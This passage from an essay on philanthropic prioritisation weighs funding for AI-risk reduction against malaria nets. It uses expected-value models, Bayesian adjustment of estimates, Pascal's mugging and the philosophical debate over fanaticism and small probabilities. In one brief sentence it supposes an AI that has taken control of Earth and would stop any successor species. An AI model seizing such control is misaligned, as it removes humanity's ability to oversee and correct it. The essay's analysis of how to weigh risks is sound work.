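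p × V × ∫ e^(−rt) dt ≈ p × V/r.

Tarsney chooses values unfavourable to longtermism. He sets V at 6 billion, roughly today's level. For p, he supposes that if humanity spent a thousand years working only on its survival, it could raise its chance of surviving that period by one percentage point. Since $1 million buys two trillionths of that labour, p is 2 × 10⁻¹⁴.

In a second model, people start settling the stars in the year 3022. They spread at a tenth of the speed of light, and 300 million people live around the average star. The number of settled stars then grows roughly with the cube of time. The table shows how many times as much good the research does as the health programmes:

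| Cancelling events per year | Humanity stays on Earth | Humanity settles the stars |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 0.000012 | 0.00034 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 0.00012 | 3.3 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 0.0012 | 33,000 |
| 1 in a million | 0.012 | 47 million |

If humanity spreads to the stars, the research has the higher expected value when these events happen less often than about once every 7,400 years. If humanity stays on Earth, they have to happen less often than once every 83 million years. Tarsney considers the second threshold extremely demanding, because another intelligent species might evolve on Earth more often than that.

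But the result for Earth depends heavily on p. On Greaves and MacAskill's figures, $1 million spent on AI lowers this century's risk by 10⁻⁸, which is 500,000 times Tarsney's p. If we ignore the difference between a century and a thousand years, the research then wins on Earth as long as the rate of cancelling events is below 0.6% a year. Tarsney thinks his p is almost certainly far too pessimistic, and he mentions another estimate that implies at least 10⁻⁷.

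He then allows for the chance that the true values favour longtermism more than the ones he chose. He thinks there is at least a 1 in 1,000 chance that we settle the stars and, if we do, at least a 1 in 1,000 chance of no more than one cancelling event per million years. He also thinks there is at least a one in a million chance of a future in which computers powered by the average star run 10²⁵ happy minds at a time. With these chances included, the research is worth at least 160 billion times as much as the health programmes, even with the pessimistic p.

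Nearly all of that value comes from a future in which all three things are true, and Tarsney's minimum probability for this combination is one in a trillion. One of the paper's reviewers thought that some possibilities might deserve probabilities as low as 10⁻¹⁰⁰⁰, which would remove them from the calculation. Tarsney thinks that is overconfident, but he worries about a case for longtermism that depends on tiny probabilities.

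Tarsney's example is pandemic research, and AI doesn't fit it perfectly. An AI that kills everyone may itself count as an intelligent civilization, so the funder has to aim for a good civilization, not just any civilization. Both the good and the bad outcome could be very stable, because a safe AI might prevent later catastrophes, and an AI that had taken control of Earth would probably prevent a new species from replacing it. By his reasoning, this stability favours AI work over attempts to change institutions or values, which later generations can more easily reverse.

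### How long the protection lasts

A grant may also reduce the risk for only a few years. For example, the next government might repeal a law that limits computing power for AI. *The Value of Existential Risk Mitigation*, Muñoz Morán's technical report for Rethink Priorities, extends Ord's model to allow for this. In this version, the risk and the value can differ from year to year, and the funder's effect lasts for a chosen number of years.

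In one of his examples, the risk of extinction is 0.2229% a year for a century, or about 20% in total, and 0.01% a year after that. The world ends after 10,000 years in any case. If every year has the same value and a funder halves the risk for the first five years, the expected gain equals about 29 years of the world at its current value. Halving the risk for only one year would gain about 6 years, and halving it for the whole century about 600. If the risk stayed at 0.2229% a year after the first century, the five-year effort would gain about 2.5 years.

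Muñoz Morán assumes that 8 billion people each get 0.85 years of healthy life per calendar year, so 29 years of the present world come to about 195 billion healthy years. At Tarsney's price of $100 per healthy year, health programmes would need $19 trillion to do as much good. A $1 billion AI grant would do more good than the same sum spent on health if it achieved more than 1/19,000 of that five-year halving.

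Rethink Priorities' *How bad would human extinction be?* summarizes 20 scenarios, which combine different paths for risk and for value. In some of them, humanity faces several periods of unusual danger, called Great Filters, and the time of perils is the special case with only one. The gain from reducing risk is finite in all 20 scenarios, but an unlikely scenario can still dominate the average. One worth a trillion times as much as the others would do so even at odds of one in a million. Finite gains therefore don't support Rethink Priorities' conclusion that a scenario with a minuscule probability won't overshadow the rest. Rethink Priorities argues more convincingly that vast value appears only in certain scenarios, and that these need the reduction in risk to last for a relatively long time.

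The post *Reducing the nearterm risk of human extinction is not astronomically cost-effective?* argues that the benefits of reducing extinction risk will probably disappear within years or decades, as the measurable effects of health programmes do. It also reports that another Rethink Priorities model counts no benefits after the year 3023 from reducing existential risk. If only the next ten centuries count, AI's lead on Greaves and MacAskill's restricted estimate falls from 4,000 to about 4. But the analogy with health programmes is weak. Someone saved from malaria by a bed net would still die of something else within decades, while extinction would also prevent all later generations from existing. A funder needs a specific reason to stop counting after a thousand years, such as a high risk of later catastrophes.

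### What remains of AI's lead

We can now recalculate the lead over malaria nets, keeping Greaves and MacAskill's 10 billion lives per century and $4,000 per life saved by nets. Their $1 billion for AI cuts this century's extinction risk by 0.001 percentage points, because they put the risk from AI at only 0.1%. If AI accounts for the whole of a 20% risk and $1 billion still removes 1% of it, the cut is 0.2 percentage points. The table shows how many times as much good the money does as nets:

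| Risk per century after this one | Cut of 0.001 percentage points | Cut of 0.2 percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | 4,000 | 800,000 |
| 0.1% | 400 | 80,000 |
| 1% | 40 | 8,000 |
| 20% | 2 | 400 |

Only a lead of 2 is small enough for diminishing returns to justify giving a large share to nets. But that lead comes from combining a 0.1% risk from AI with a total risk of 20% in every later century, so nearly all the danger has to come from something other than AI. Someone who believes that would have little reason to focus on AI.

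If AI is the only source of extinction risk and that risk stays constant, Thorstad's formula gives a lead of 400, however large the risk is. Removing 1% of the risk is worth 1% of ten billion lives, or 100 million lives at $10 each. The lead was 40 trillion on Greaves and MacAskill's main estimate, but only ten times Thorstad's figure on their restricted one. With a lead of 400, AI should still get more than 99% of the money under either of the diminishing-returns curves used earlier.

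The lead now depends much more on how much of the risk the money removes, and the 1% is a guess. If the risk stays constant, $1 billion has to remove at least 1/40,000 of this century's total risk to match nets, and 1/8,000 to do five times as well. Suppose it removes 0.1% instead of 1%, and protects us for only five years of a century in which the danger is evenly spread. The lead falls from 400 to 2, and a split becomes reasonable. (If most of the danger from AI comes in those five years, the short protection costs much less.)

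However, this assumes the funder is certain that the risk will stay at 20%. If the funder sees a 1% chance that it will fall to 0.01% after this century, the same weak and short-lived protection does about 42 times as much good as nets.

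## Whether limits on credence stop the argument

In the last example, AI's lead over nets rose from 2 to about 42 because the funder saw a 1% chance that the danger would pass. That 1% is a *credence*, the probability a person assigns to a claim. Small credences in very large benefits can decide the whole comparison, so critics have proposed three ways of limiting them:

- *Adjusting estimates.* A funder should pull an estimate towards what it would have expected without it, and pull harder the less reliable the estimate is.
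- *Penalizing size.* The probability of having a huge effect should fall as the claimed effect grows.
- *Capping models.* No speculative model should get a credence near certainty, or settle a decision by itself.

Adjusting estimates and penalizing size change only the numbers in the calculation, so both are compatible with maximizing expected value. Ignoring small probabilities outright would change the decision rule.

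### Pulling an estimate towards the prior

The beer review website BeerAdvocate ranks beers after giving each one the equivalent of ten extra reviews at the site's average score of 3.66. A beer with a single five-star review therefore scores 3.78, while a beer with a hundred five-star reviews scores 4.88. Karnofsky used this example in GiveWell's *Why we can’t take expected value estimates literally (even when they’re unbiased)* (2011). The site average works as a *prior*, what we expect before seeing evidence about the particular case.

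Estimates of a charity's value don't come with a number of reviews, so Karnofsky described their reliability by the size of their likely error. Dario Amodei, who now runs Anthropic, worked out the mathematics for him. Suppose the prior is a normal distribution (a bell curve) with mean m and standard deviation σ, and an estimate E has a normally distributed error with standard deviation s. The adjusted value is the average of m and E, weighted by the inverse of their variances:

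(m/σ² + E/s²) ÷ (1/σ² + 1/s²).

Let the prior have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. Someone estimates that a grant is worth 1,000, but the figure is so rough that the true value could easily be 0 or 2,000, so s is also 1,000. The estimate then gets a millionth of the weight of the prior, and the adjusted value is

1,000 ÷ (1,000² + 1) ≈ 0.001,

which is barely above the prior mean of 0. In general, an estimate of X with an error of X becomes X/(X² + 1). A claim of 10 is worth about 0.1 and a claim of a million is worth about a millionth, so the more extravagant claim counts for less.

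Instead of making this adjustment, donors who distrust an estimate often multiply it by some small number. If they assume a 99.99% chance that the estimate of 1,000 is worthless, they are left with 0.1, which sounds cautious but is a hundred times the adjusted value. Karnofsky objected that such discounts aren't tied to how unreliable the estimate is. The same objection could be raised against Greaves and MacAskill's use of a 0.1% risk from AI instead of the experts' 1–10%. But a critic who applies the full adjustment to their lowered figure may be counting some of the same doubts twice.

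Smith and Winkler named and analysed a further problem in *The Optimizer's Curse* (2006). Even if every estimate is unbiased, the option with the highest estimate will on average turn out worse than estimated, because it is more likely than the others to have been overestimated. In their example, quoted in the EA Forum's entry *Optimizer's curse*, three options are all worth zero and each estimate has a standard error of 1, but the highest estimate averages 0.85. Karnofsky did not name the curse, but Coverage Critic's *The optimizer's curse wrong-way reductions* (2019) treats his adjustment as a proposed solution to it.

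The curse can be severe when estimates are off by orders of magnitude. Suppose ten causes are equally good, and each estimate is typically too high or too low by a factor of ten. The best-looking cause will then typically seem about 35 times as good as it is. For the curse alone to make it seem 4,000 times as good, the typical error would have to be a factor of about 220. AI estimates could be that far off. Greaves and MacAskill's pessimistic inputs for the size of the risk and the share of it that money removes are together 100,000 times lower than the ones they use.

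However, the curse matters less when the options differ widely. In Smith and Winkler's simulations, the expected disappointment shrank as the true values moved apart, and this still held after they corrected some of the figures (2007). A funder therefore can't infer from the curse that AI's lead is false, and has to decide how large a lead was plausible to begin with.

### How much depends on the shape of the prior

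The normal prior in Karnofsky's example makes a true value of 1,000 about 10²¹⁷⁰⁰⁰ times less likely than a value of 0. Even if a million independent studies each gave an estimate of 1,000 with an error of 1,000, the adjusted value would be only 500. Anyone who had that much evidence should conclude that the prior was wrong.

We can replace the bell curve with a *heavy-tailed* prior, which gives extreme values more probability. In the Cauchy distribution, the chance of a value larger than x falls roughly in proportion to 1/x. With a Cauchy prior centred on 0 and half its probability between −1 and 1, the same estimate of 1,000 is adjusted to about 0.95 instead of 0.001. An estimate of a million with an error of a million is also adjusted to about 0.95, because the lower probability offsets the larger claim. If this chance falls more slowly, say in proportion to 1/√x, a claim 100 times as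 large is worth about ten times as much after the adjustment. Larger claims are worth less after the adjustment only if the chance falls faster than 1/x.

Toby Ord agreed in a comment on GiveWell's post that donors should pull estimates towards a prior, but he denied that a normal or log-normal prior was right for existential risk. Karnofsky thought the log-normal was a more reasonable approximation than Ord did, and that most of his own argument didn't depend on it.

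With a log-normal prior, the order of magnitude follows a bell curve. Suppose a funder starts out thinking that AI is as likely to be worse than malaria nets as better, and then sees Greaves and MacAskill's estimate of a 4,000-fold lead. The table shows the lead the funder should expect, depending on the standard deviation of the prior and of the error in the estimate, both expressed as factors:

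| Spread of the prior | Expected lead before the estimate | After it, if the error is 100-fold | After it, if the error is 10-fold |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3-fold | 1.8 | 2.8 | 7.6 |
| 10-fold | 14 | 44 | 240 |
| 100-fold | 40,000 | 13,000 | 6,300 |

In the last row, the estimate *lowers* the expected lead. That lead depends mostly on a small chance that AI is millions of times as good as nets, and an estimate of only 4,000 makes that chance smaller.

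Only the narrowest prior shrinks the lead enough for diminishing returns to justify a large split. That prior gives a thousandfold lead a chance of about one in six billion, which is hard to defend. Coefficient Giving already assumes, in setting a 1,000x bar for health grants, that some ways of spending money do a thousand times as much good as others. The long search for the best charities that led to nets was mostly confined to global health, so it is weak evidence for a sceptic's claim that AI spending is unlikely to beat nets by much.

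Karnofsky didn't intend anyone to settle such questions with a formula, because he thought that the choice of comparison group for a prior was too debatable and that his intuitions drew on more information than he could write down. He also accepted that a charity working on existential risk could overcome the adjustment if it made a strong case for its impact that didn't rest only on the size of the stakes.

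The error in the estimate can also shrink. Amodei commented in 2011 that most of the extreme technologies people worried about were poorly understood and relatively far off, so people could learn little from detailed calculations. Researchers can now study AI systems directly, which should make estimates of the danger more reliable, but they still can't observe how much a particular grant reduces that danger.

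### Making huge effects improbable

*Pascal's mugging* is a thought experiment in which a stranger asks for five dollars and promises to save N lives by magic. However unlikely the promise is, there seems to be some N large enough to make paying worthwhile. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk who invented the case, discusses a possible solution in *Pascal’s Muggle* (Yudkowsky, 2013).

A common rule halves the probability of a hypothesis for every extra bit needed to describe it, so a 20-bit hypothesis starts at about one in a million. This rule doesn't stop the mugger, who can describe an enormous number in very few words, such as a googolplex (a 1 followed by 10¹⁰⁰ zeros). The promised benefit can therefore grow much faster than the probability falls, and the sum of expected values over all such hypotheses never settles on a finite number.

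The economist Robin Hanson suggested penalizing the size of the effect as well. If N people exist, only a handful can each control what happens to all the others. Before looking at any evidence, a person should therefore assume about a 1/N chance of being in that position. The expected benefit is then N × 1/N = 1 life, whatever N is. Yudkowsky calls this a *leverage penalty*.

Evidence can still make the offer worth taking. Suppose the mugger tears open the sky, and this is a billion times more likely if the promise is true than if it is false. The probability that the promise is true rises to about a billion divided by N, so the expected benefit of paying five dollars rises to about a billion lives. Promising a larger N would not increase this benefit, because the probability would fall in proportion.

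The main objection is that no amount of ordinary evidence could convince someone that they have such leverage. To overcome odds of one in a googolplex, a person would need more evidence than a brain could take in, and a hallucination would always be a more likely explanation. Yudkowsky imagines a physicist whose colleague finds simple equations that explain dark energy and fit all the telescope data. If the equations also mean that our descendants could create a googolplex people, the physicist has to reject them, because they imply that people now on Earth have too much influence. Rejecting good physics for this reason seems absurd.

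At the stakes in the actual dispute, this objection is much weaker, but so is the penalty. Yudkowsky considers a future with 10⁸⁰ centuries of life, whose existence depends on the roughly 10¹¹ humans who have lived so far. He puts the prior probability of being in their position at about 10⁻⁶⁸. That corresponds to 226 bits of evidence, and he thinks we get this almost immediately by looking around, since nearly all the other lives in such a universe would look nothing like ours. (If far more people live in simulations of our time than in the real one, our leverage is smaller, but the penalty doesn't require us to believe that.)

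On Greaves and MacAskill's restricted estimate, the numbers are even smaller. If 10¹⁴ people will live and 10¹⁰ of them live in this century, a person's prior chance of living in this century is 1 in 10,000, and knowing the date is enough evidence to overcome it. If only 10,000 people ever do much to prevent the catastrophe, the prior chance of being one of them is 1 in 10 billion. A donor with billions of dollars and a staff of AI grantmakers has good evidence of being unusually well placed.

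But this evidence doesn't show that the grants work. In 2015 the journalist Dylan Matthews complained that nobody understands AI risk well enough to distinguish a charity that cuts it by a minuscule amount from one that cuts it by vastly less. Slate Star Codex's *Stop Adding Zeroes* (2015) replied that people who work on AI risk rarely rely on such tiny probabilities. Greaves and MacAskill's figures fit both views, because $100 lowers the risk by only 10⁻¹² and $1 billion lowers it by 1 in 100,000. The second figure is the relevant one for a large funder, and it is no smaller than many risks that governments pay to reduce. The funder still has to find out whether it is roughly right, and the leverage penalty doesn't help with that.

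Yudkowsky wasn't fully satisfied with the penalty either. He thought that someone who gives a claim a probability of 10⁻¹⁰⁰ and then sees strong evidence for it should question that number rather than mechanically multiply it by the strength of the evidence. The same advice applies to a funder with a narrow prior who keeps finding evidence of a large lead.

### Cluster thinking and the "same ballpark"

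Karnofsky made a broader proposal in GiveWell's *Sequence thinking vs. cluster thinking* (2014). In *sequence thinking*, we break a decision into questions, make our best guess at each one, and accept whatever conclusion follows. The maximizing argument uses sequence thinking. In *cluster thinking*, we look at the decision from several perspectives, some of them crude, and weight their conclusions by how much we trust each perspective.

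*Sequence thinking vs. cluster thinking* compares a charity that vaccinates children against rotavirus with one that does research to improve the odds of settling space. A sequence thinker could multiply a small chance of success by an enormous future population and choose the research. A cluster thinker would treat that calculation as one perspective among several, and might give more weight to the record of vaccines and the poor record of very speculative plans. A cluster thinker would also give no more weight to an uncertain argument that one cause is 100,000 times as good as another than to an uncertain argument that it is 10 times as good.

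This limit makes sense if a faulty model can produce a huge number as easily as a modest one, because the number's size is then no reason to trust it. However, cluster thinking is harder to check than sequence thinking. According to the EA Forum's entry *Sequence vs. cluster thinking*, sequence thinking has the advantage of making assumptions highly transparent.

In 2016, Karnofsky linked cluster thinking to his judgment that the plausible worldviews were "in the same ballpark of expected value". But, in line with an objection he had already stated, a 1% credence that one cause is 10,000 times better than another still makes it about 100 times better in expectation, even if the remaining 99% is on the two being equally good. Forbidding certainty about speculative models is therefore far too weak to stop the argument.

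A cluster thinker could average the orders of magnitude instead. A 1% weight on four orders of magnitude (a 10,000-fold lead) and a 99% weight on zero (no lead) gives 0.04 orders of magnitude, or about a 1.1-fold lead. That makes the causes roughly comparable, but it isn't an expected value, and a funder who averages this way has given up premise 6. Karnofsky wanted to remain risk neutral, so he needed to dispute the 10,000-fold estimate itself or have a credence in it far below 1%.

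### What would justify a lower credence

If AI spending is worthless unless the model is right, a 10,000-fold lead falls to fivefold at a credence of 1 in 2,000. A 4,000-fold lead falls to fivefold at 1 in 800. (This assumes a common unit of value, which credence divided between moral theories may not provide.)

One reason for low credence is that similar estimates have a poor record. Karnofsky wrote in 2011 that the more GiveWell dug into a cost-effectiveness estimate, the more unwarranted optimism it found. But a poor record justifies only a limited amount of doubt. Under Laplace's rule of succession, a standard way to estimate a probability from past cases, n failures and no successes imply a chance of 1/(n + 2) that the next case succeeds. A funder would need to see about 800 comparable claims fail before giving the next one a 1 in 800 chance of being right, and probably no one has checked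 that many claims about preventing human extinction.

Disagreement also justifies some doubt. Karnofsky said he was unsure about each worldview partly because intelligent, reasonable people knew the arguments for it and still rejected it. But other such people accept the arguments for focusing on AI, so the disagreement is as good a reason to avoid credences near zero as to avoid credences near one.

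A funder could also argue that the calculation leaves out part of the value of nets. Saving lives may make a country richer or more stable, which could slightly improve humanity's long-run prospects. If a dollar spent on nets lowers existential risk by a thousandth as much as a dollar spent on AI, AI's lead can't exceed 1,000-fold, however many people the future holds. On Greaves and MacAskill's main estimate, this would cut the lead from 40 trillion-fold to about 1,000-fold without any appeal to tiny credences. To cut it to fivefold, though, a dollar spent on nets would have to lower the risk by nearly a fifth as much as a dollar spent on AI. That would be a remarkable coincidence, and economic growth might also raise the risk by speeding up dangerous technology.

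These are reasons to think that AI spending does less good, or that nets do more, than the argument assumes. A funder who picks a credence of 1 in 800 because it permits a balanced budget has no such reason, since wanting to fund several causes is not evidence of how much good any of them does.

Working backwards from a conclusion can still be legitimate, because a valid argument for something absurd must have a false premise. Karnofsky treated a conflict with common sense as a sign that an estimate lay far outside his prior. The EA Forum post *What is so wrong with the dogmatic solution to recklessness* similarly argues for extreme confidence that the mugger is lying or mistaken, because refusing to hand over your wallet is obviously rational. According to the post, this doesn't rule out every long shot, since some are still worth taking and new evidence can make others so. Open Philanthropy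 was less sure that such confidence could be justified, because people have been badly wrong about the basic structure of reality before. Even someone who is 99.99999% sure that the mugger's promise to help a trillion beings is false should still expect to help 100,000 of them by paying five dollars.

The more secure an intuition is, the further it can justify lowering a credence. Almost everyone agrees that the mugger should get nothing, so we have good grounds to think that any reasoning to the contrary is flawed. But thoughtful people disagree about whether a large foundation should spend nearly all its money on AI risk, so a funder who finds that conclusion uncomfortable has much weaker grounds for thinking that the credences behind it are wrong.

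## Fanaticism and tiny probabilities of vast value

A funder can accept the credences but reject premise 6, that a donor should maximize expected value. People usually reject it because it leads to *fanaticism*. According to *Summary: In Defence of Fanaticism*, Greaves and MacAskill think objections of this kind are among the strongest against strong longtermism.

*In defense of fanaticism* (Wilkinson, 2022) defines fanaticism as the view that, for any probability ε above zero, however small, and any finite amount of good v, there is some finite amount V such that a chance ε of V, and otherwise nothing, is better than v for certain. Anyone who maximizes expected value has to accept this if there is no limit to how good an outcome can be, because some V will always be larger than v/ε. If v is a million lives and ε is one in a billion, any V above 10¹⁵ lives is enough.

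*Pascal's mugging* (Bostrom 2009) turns Yudkowsky's thought experiment into a dialogue. A mugger promises Pascal happy days in return for his wallet. Pascal puts the chance that the mugger has magic powers and will keep his promise at 1 in 10 quadrillion, and he values the money in the wallet at one happy day. A promise of 10 quadrillion happy days would make the exchange exactly fair, so the mugger offers 1,000 quadrillion, which are worth 100 days in expectation. Pascal has already said that twice as many happy days are always twice as good, and that he is neither averse to risk nor inclined to discount the future, so he has no grounds for refusing and hands over the wallet.

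### A chain of good trades

Fanaticism is harder to reject than the mugging suggests. In *A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values*, Beckstead and Thomas (2023) imagine a dying person who holds a ticket for one more year of happy life. The devil offers to swap it for a ticket that gives ten years with probability 0.999, then for one that gives 100 years with probability 0.999², and so on. After 50,000 trades, the ticket promises 10⁵⁰⁰⁰⁰ years but has less than a 1 in 10²¹ chance of working, and the person dies that night.

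The chain is shorter if each trade lowers the probability by 1% of its current level. Suppose the payoff is a number of lives saved, and each trade makes it ten times larger:

| Trades | Probability | Lives saved if it works | Expected lives saved |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 0.99 | 10 | 9.9 |
| 10 | 0.90 | 10¹⁰ | 9 × 10⁹ |
| 100 | 0.37 | 10¹⁰⁰ | 3.7 × 10⁹⁹ |
| 1,000 | 0.00004 | 10¹⁰⁰⁰ | 4.3 × 10⁹⁹⁵ |

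Every trade multiplies the expected number of lives by 9.9, and it seems unreasonable to turn any of them down. But together they replace a life saved for certain with a 1 in 23,000 chance of saving anyone, and more trades can make that chance as small as we like.

We can respond in three ways. We can take every trade, which is fanaticism (Beckstead and Thomas call it "recklessness"). We can refuse one of the trades, which they call "timidity". Or we can say that each ticket is better than the one before, but the last is not better than the first. This gives up *transitivity*, the principle that if A is better than B and B is better than C, then A is better than C.

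Someone who gives up transitivity and still prefers the first ticket to the last could pay a little for each of the 1,000 trades, then pay again to get the first ticket back. They would end up with the ticket they started with and less money. A funder with preferences like these could not rank its grants from best to worst. Beckstead and Thomas leave this option mostly to other philosophers, though they think their paradox is a fair reason to take it more seriously.

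Refusing a trade means accepting that no increase in the payoff, however large, can make up for losing 1% of the probability at that point. Beckstead and Thomas make this harder to accept with a raffle. There is a 10% chance that someone draws the golden ticket, in which case a machine saves 1,000 lives. An engineer redesigns the machine to save 10,000 lives, but it now has a 1% chance of failing, in which case it saves 999. The next design saves 100,000, or 998 if it fails. Each redesign saves ten times as many lives if the machine works and one fewer if the ticket is drawn and the machine fails, which has a probability of 1 in 1,000. After 1,000 redesigns, the machine saves 10¹⁰⁰³ lives or, if it fails, nobody. A timid funder who prefers a 10% chance of saving 1,000 lives to a 9.9% chance of saving 10¹⁰⁰³ has to say that at least one redesign was not an improvement.

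Taking every trade also leads to a problem. In the St Petersburg gamble, someone tosses a coin until it lands heads. The gamble saves two lives if this happens on the first toss, four if it happens on the second, eight on the third, and so on. Each possibility adds one life to the expected value (½ × 2, ¼ × 4, ⅛ × 8), so the total is infinite. The gamble is therefore better than any result it can have. A player who had just saved a trillion lives would have to prefer to give them up and play again. Beckstead and Thomas show that fanatics face gambles like this even if they don't accept expected value theory.

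Fanatics also have to prefer any chance of an infinite good to any finite good. Suppose our descendants are almost sure that infinite value is impossible, and can spend their resources either on building a utopia or on looking for infinite value. If they were fanatics, they would probably keep looking until they were completely certain it was impossible. This might change little about a funder's choices today. A civilization that survives and flourishes is the most likely to find infinite value if it exists, so a funder who wanted it would still have reason to fund work on AI risk. But only the change in the probability of survival would matter, not whether the future held 10¹⁴ people or 10²⁴.

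### Wilkinson's defence and Russell's reply

Wilkinson accepts fanaticism because he thinks the alternatives are worse. He gives little weight to our intuitions against it, since people handle small probabilities badly. In one experiment he cites, people would pay nothing to insure against a 1% chance of a catastrophic loss. In another, jurors were as likely to convict on fingerprint evidence with a 1 in 100 chance of a false match as on evidence with a 1 in 1,000,000 chance.

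One of his arguments is that multiplying all the payoffs in two gambles by the same number shouldn't change which gamble is better. Suppose we think that no payoff at odds of one in a billion is better than saving 1,000 lives for certain. If some payoff at those odds is better than saving one life for certain, then multiplying both payoffs by 1,000 changes the ranking. We can avoid this by saying that no payoff at those odds is better than even the smallest certain benefit. But then, somewhere between one in a billion and certainty, there must be two probabilities, as close together as we like, where no benefit at the lower one, however large, is better than a trivial benefit at the higher one.

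The argument Wilkinson finds most convincing concerns the Indus Valley civilization of the Bronze Age, about which historians know little. Suppose a funder can save 1,000 lives for certain or take a one-in-a-million chance of saving a vast number. The funder cares about the total value of the world, including the past, and is very uncertain how good life in the Indus Valley was. If this uncertainty follows a Cauchy distribution, with half the probability within a billion lives of the centre, a certain gain of 1,000 lives makes little difference to the chance that the total reaches any given level. The long shot gives at least as good a chance of reaching each level, and a better chance of reaching some. Nearly all decision theories imply that such an option is better, a principle called *stochastic dominance*.

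So even a funder who rejects fanaticism should choose the long shot. But if historians first found out exactly what happened in the Indus Valley, the same funder would no longer think the long shot was better, whatever the historians found. Wilkinson thinks it is irrational to make a choice when you already know you would reject it if you knew more.

Russell (2021), in *On two arguments for Fanaticism*, replies that fanatics also have preferences they know they would abandon after learning more. Suppose a fanatic compares two separate St Petersburg gambles, and the second has slightly larger prizes. The second is better by stochastic dominance. But whatever it pays will be finite, and the fanatic prefers the first gamble to any finite prize. So the fanatic knows that, after seeing the second gamble's result, they will no longer think it better than the first. If fanaticism is true, stochastic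 dominance and Wilkinson's principle about learning more can't both be true, so they can't together support fanaticism.

Russell replies similarly to another of Beckstead and Thomas's objections to timidity, that it makes our choices depend on lives in distant galaxies that we can't affect. Take the St Petersburg gamble and two others that save one fewer life at the same odds. Each of those is worse, so having one of them here and the other in a distant galaxy should be worse than having the St Petersburg gamble in both places. Russell then uses an extra coin to link the two worse gambles. On heads, the first saves one life and the second saves one fewer than twice the St Petersburg result. On tails, they swap. Together they always save twice the St Petersburg result, so the two combinations save the same number of lives however the coins land. If only the number of lives matters and stochastic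 dominance is true, what happens in the distant galaxy must sometimes affect which gamble is better here.

This second argument for fanaticism works again if we restrict it to gambles with finitely many outcomes, but Russell is not sure what would justify the restriction. He doesn't know whether fanaticism is true. The grants a foundation considers probably do have finitely many outcomes, so the restricted version may be all a fanatic needs in practice. But a funder who is less sure of the principle after seeing it fail for gambles with infinitely many outcomes isn't unreasonable. The arguments show that rejecting fanaticism has serious drawbacks, but not that we must accept it.

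### Ignoring small probabilities

The simplest way to avoid fanaticism is to ignore any outcome whose probability is below some threshold. Bradley Monton, who defends this approach, calls it "Nicolausian discounting", after Nicolaus Bernoulli, who suggested in 1714 that very small probabilities should count as zero. Monton argues that we live only once, and not long enough to take the number of long shots needed for the gains to outweigh the losses.

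Wilkinson answers that morality is different, because the state of the world depends on the decisions of countless people. If everyone takes long shots with high expected value, some of those long shots will succeed. But this requires the gambles to be largely independent. Grants for AI safety all aim to prevent the same catastrophe, which humanity will either suffer or avoid, so making more of them doesn't average out the luck in the same way. Monton's argument is therefore harder to answer for AI risk than for research on thousands of different diseases.

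One problem with thresholds is deciding how finely to divide the outcomes. A 50% chance of ten happy years is far above any plausible threshold, but those years could go in countless slightly different ways, each with a tiny probability. Ignoring all of these would make the ten years worthless. Beckstead and Thomas fix this by ignoring only the best and worst results whose combined probability is below the threshold, except to break ties. They still find the result implausible, because a chance just below the threshold of creating 10⁸⁰ lives would be no better than a chance just above it of creating one.

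### Whether AI grants are long shots

Russell gives spending on AI risk instead of malaria as an example of a real choice in which we give up a substantial good for a very small reduction in the risk of an extreme catastrophe. How small the probability is depends on what we ask about. On Greaves and MacAskill's conservative figures, and if smaller sums do proportionally less, three possible thresholds give these verdicts:

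| Event | Probability | Threshold of 1 in 10,000 | 1 in a million | 1 in a billion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI causes a catastrophe | 1 in 1,000 | counts | counts | counts |
| A $1 billion programme prevents it | 1 in 100,000 | ignored | counts | counts |
| A $1 million grant prevents it | 1 in 100 million | ignored | ignored | counts |
| A $100 donation prevents it | 1 in a trillion | ignored | ignored | ignored |

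A funder who ignores probabilities below one in a million would count a $1 billion programme's effect on the risk when judging the programme as a whole, but would reject all of it when judging it as a thousand separate grants. The money and its effects are the same, so the threshold should give the same answer both ways. As before, the relevant probability for a large funder is that of the whole programme.

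It is less clear what small donors should do. The EA Forum's *Pascal's mugging* compares working on such causes to voting, which also has only a tiny chance of making the difference but which few people consider a mugging. The comparison works because elections depend on millions of votes, just as AI safety depends on many grants. But the same reasoning could justify absurdly small actions. In the dialogue *Pascal's Mugger Strikes Again*, a stranger in a pub asks for a pint, arguing from plausible facts about the long-term future and the minuscule chance that an everyday action affects it. The comparison with voting doesn't support the stranger's request, because buying the pint isn't part of any larger effort to protect humanity.

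A threshold could also keep the AI programme but exclude the most valuable futures from the calculation. Suppose humanity, if it survives, has a 1 in 10,000 chance of filling the Milky Way. The chance that $1 billion prevents a catastrophe and humanity then fills the galaxy is 1 in 100,000 × 1 in 10,000, or one in a billion. With a threshold of one in a million, the funder would ignore this possibility and count only futures that have at least a 10% chance of happening if we survive. If those futures last just ten more centuries, AI's lead over malaria nets is again only about fourfold, and a substantial split could be justified.

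Higher estimates of the danger weaken this effect. If the chance of an AI catastrophe is 5% and $1 billion still removes 1% of that risk, the programme has a 1 in 2,000 chance of preventing the catastrophe, and futures with only a 0.2% chance of following our survival would still count. According to *Summary: Tiny Probabilities and the Value of the Far Future*, Petra Kosonen argues that discounting small probabilities does not defeat the case for the far future. That is plausible if a long future is reasonably likely once we survive AI. Someone who thinks humanity will almost certainly die out within a few centuries anyway could use a threshold to reach the opposite conclusion.

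### Tarsney's line between ordinary bets and long shots

Christian Tarsney's *Expected Value, to a Point* offers a way to draw the line without choosing a threshold. He accepts stochastic dominance and relies on our uncertainty about how much value there is elsewhere in the universe. As in the Indus Valley example, this uncertainty is wide enough that the option with the higher expected value stochastically dominates in ordinary cases. When the probabilities are small enough, neither option dominates, and we may refuse the long shot. Wilkinson reports that in an earlier version, *Exceeding Expectations*, Tarsney argued that many bets with a probability of one in a billion, and probably much lower, still fall on the ordinary side of the line. On Greaves and MacAskill's figures, a $1 billion AI programme is 10,000 times as likely to succeed as a one-in-a-billion bet.

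Unlike a threshold, this test doesn't depend on how we divide up the money. Wilkinson's result for the Cauchy distribution holds if the middle half of the distribution extends at least v/ε lives on either side of its centre, where v is the certain benefit and ε is the probability of the long shot. With $1 billion, nets would save 250,000 lives and the long shot has a 1 in 100,000 chance, so v/ε is 25 billion lives. With $100, nets would save 0.025 lives and the chance is one in a trillion, so v/ε is still 25 billion lives.

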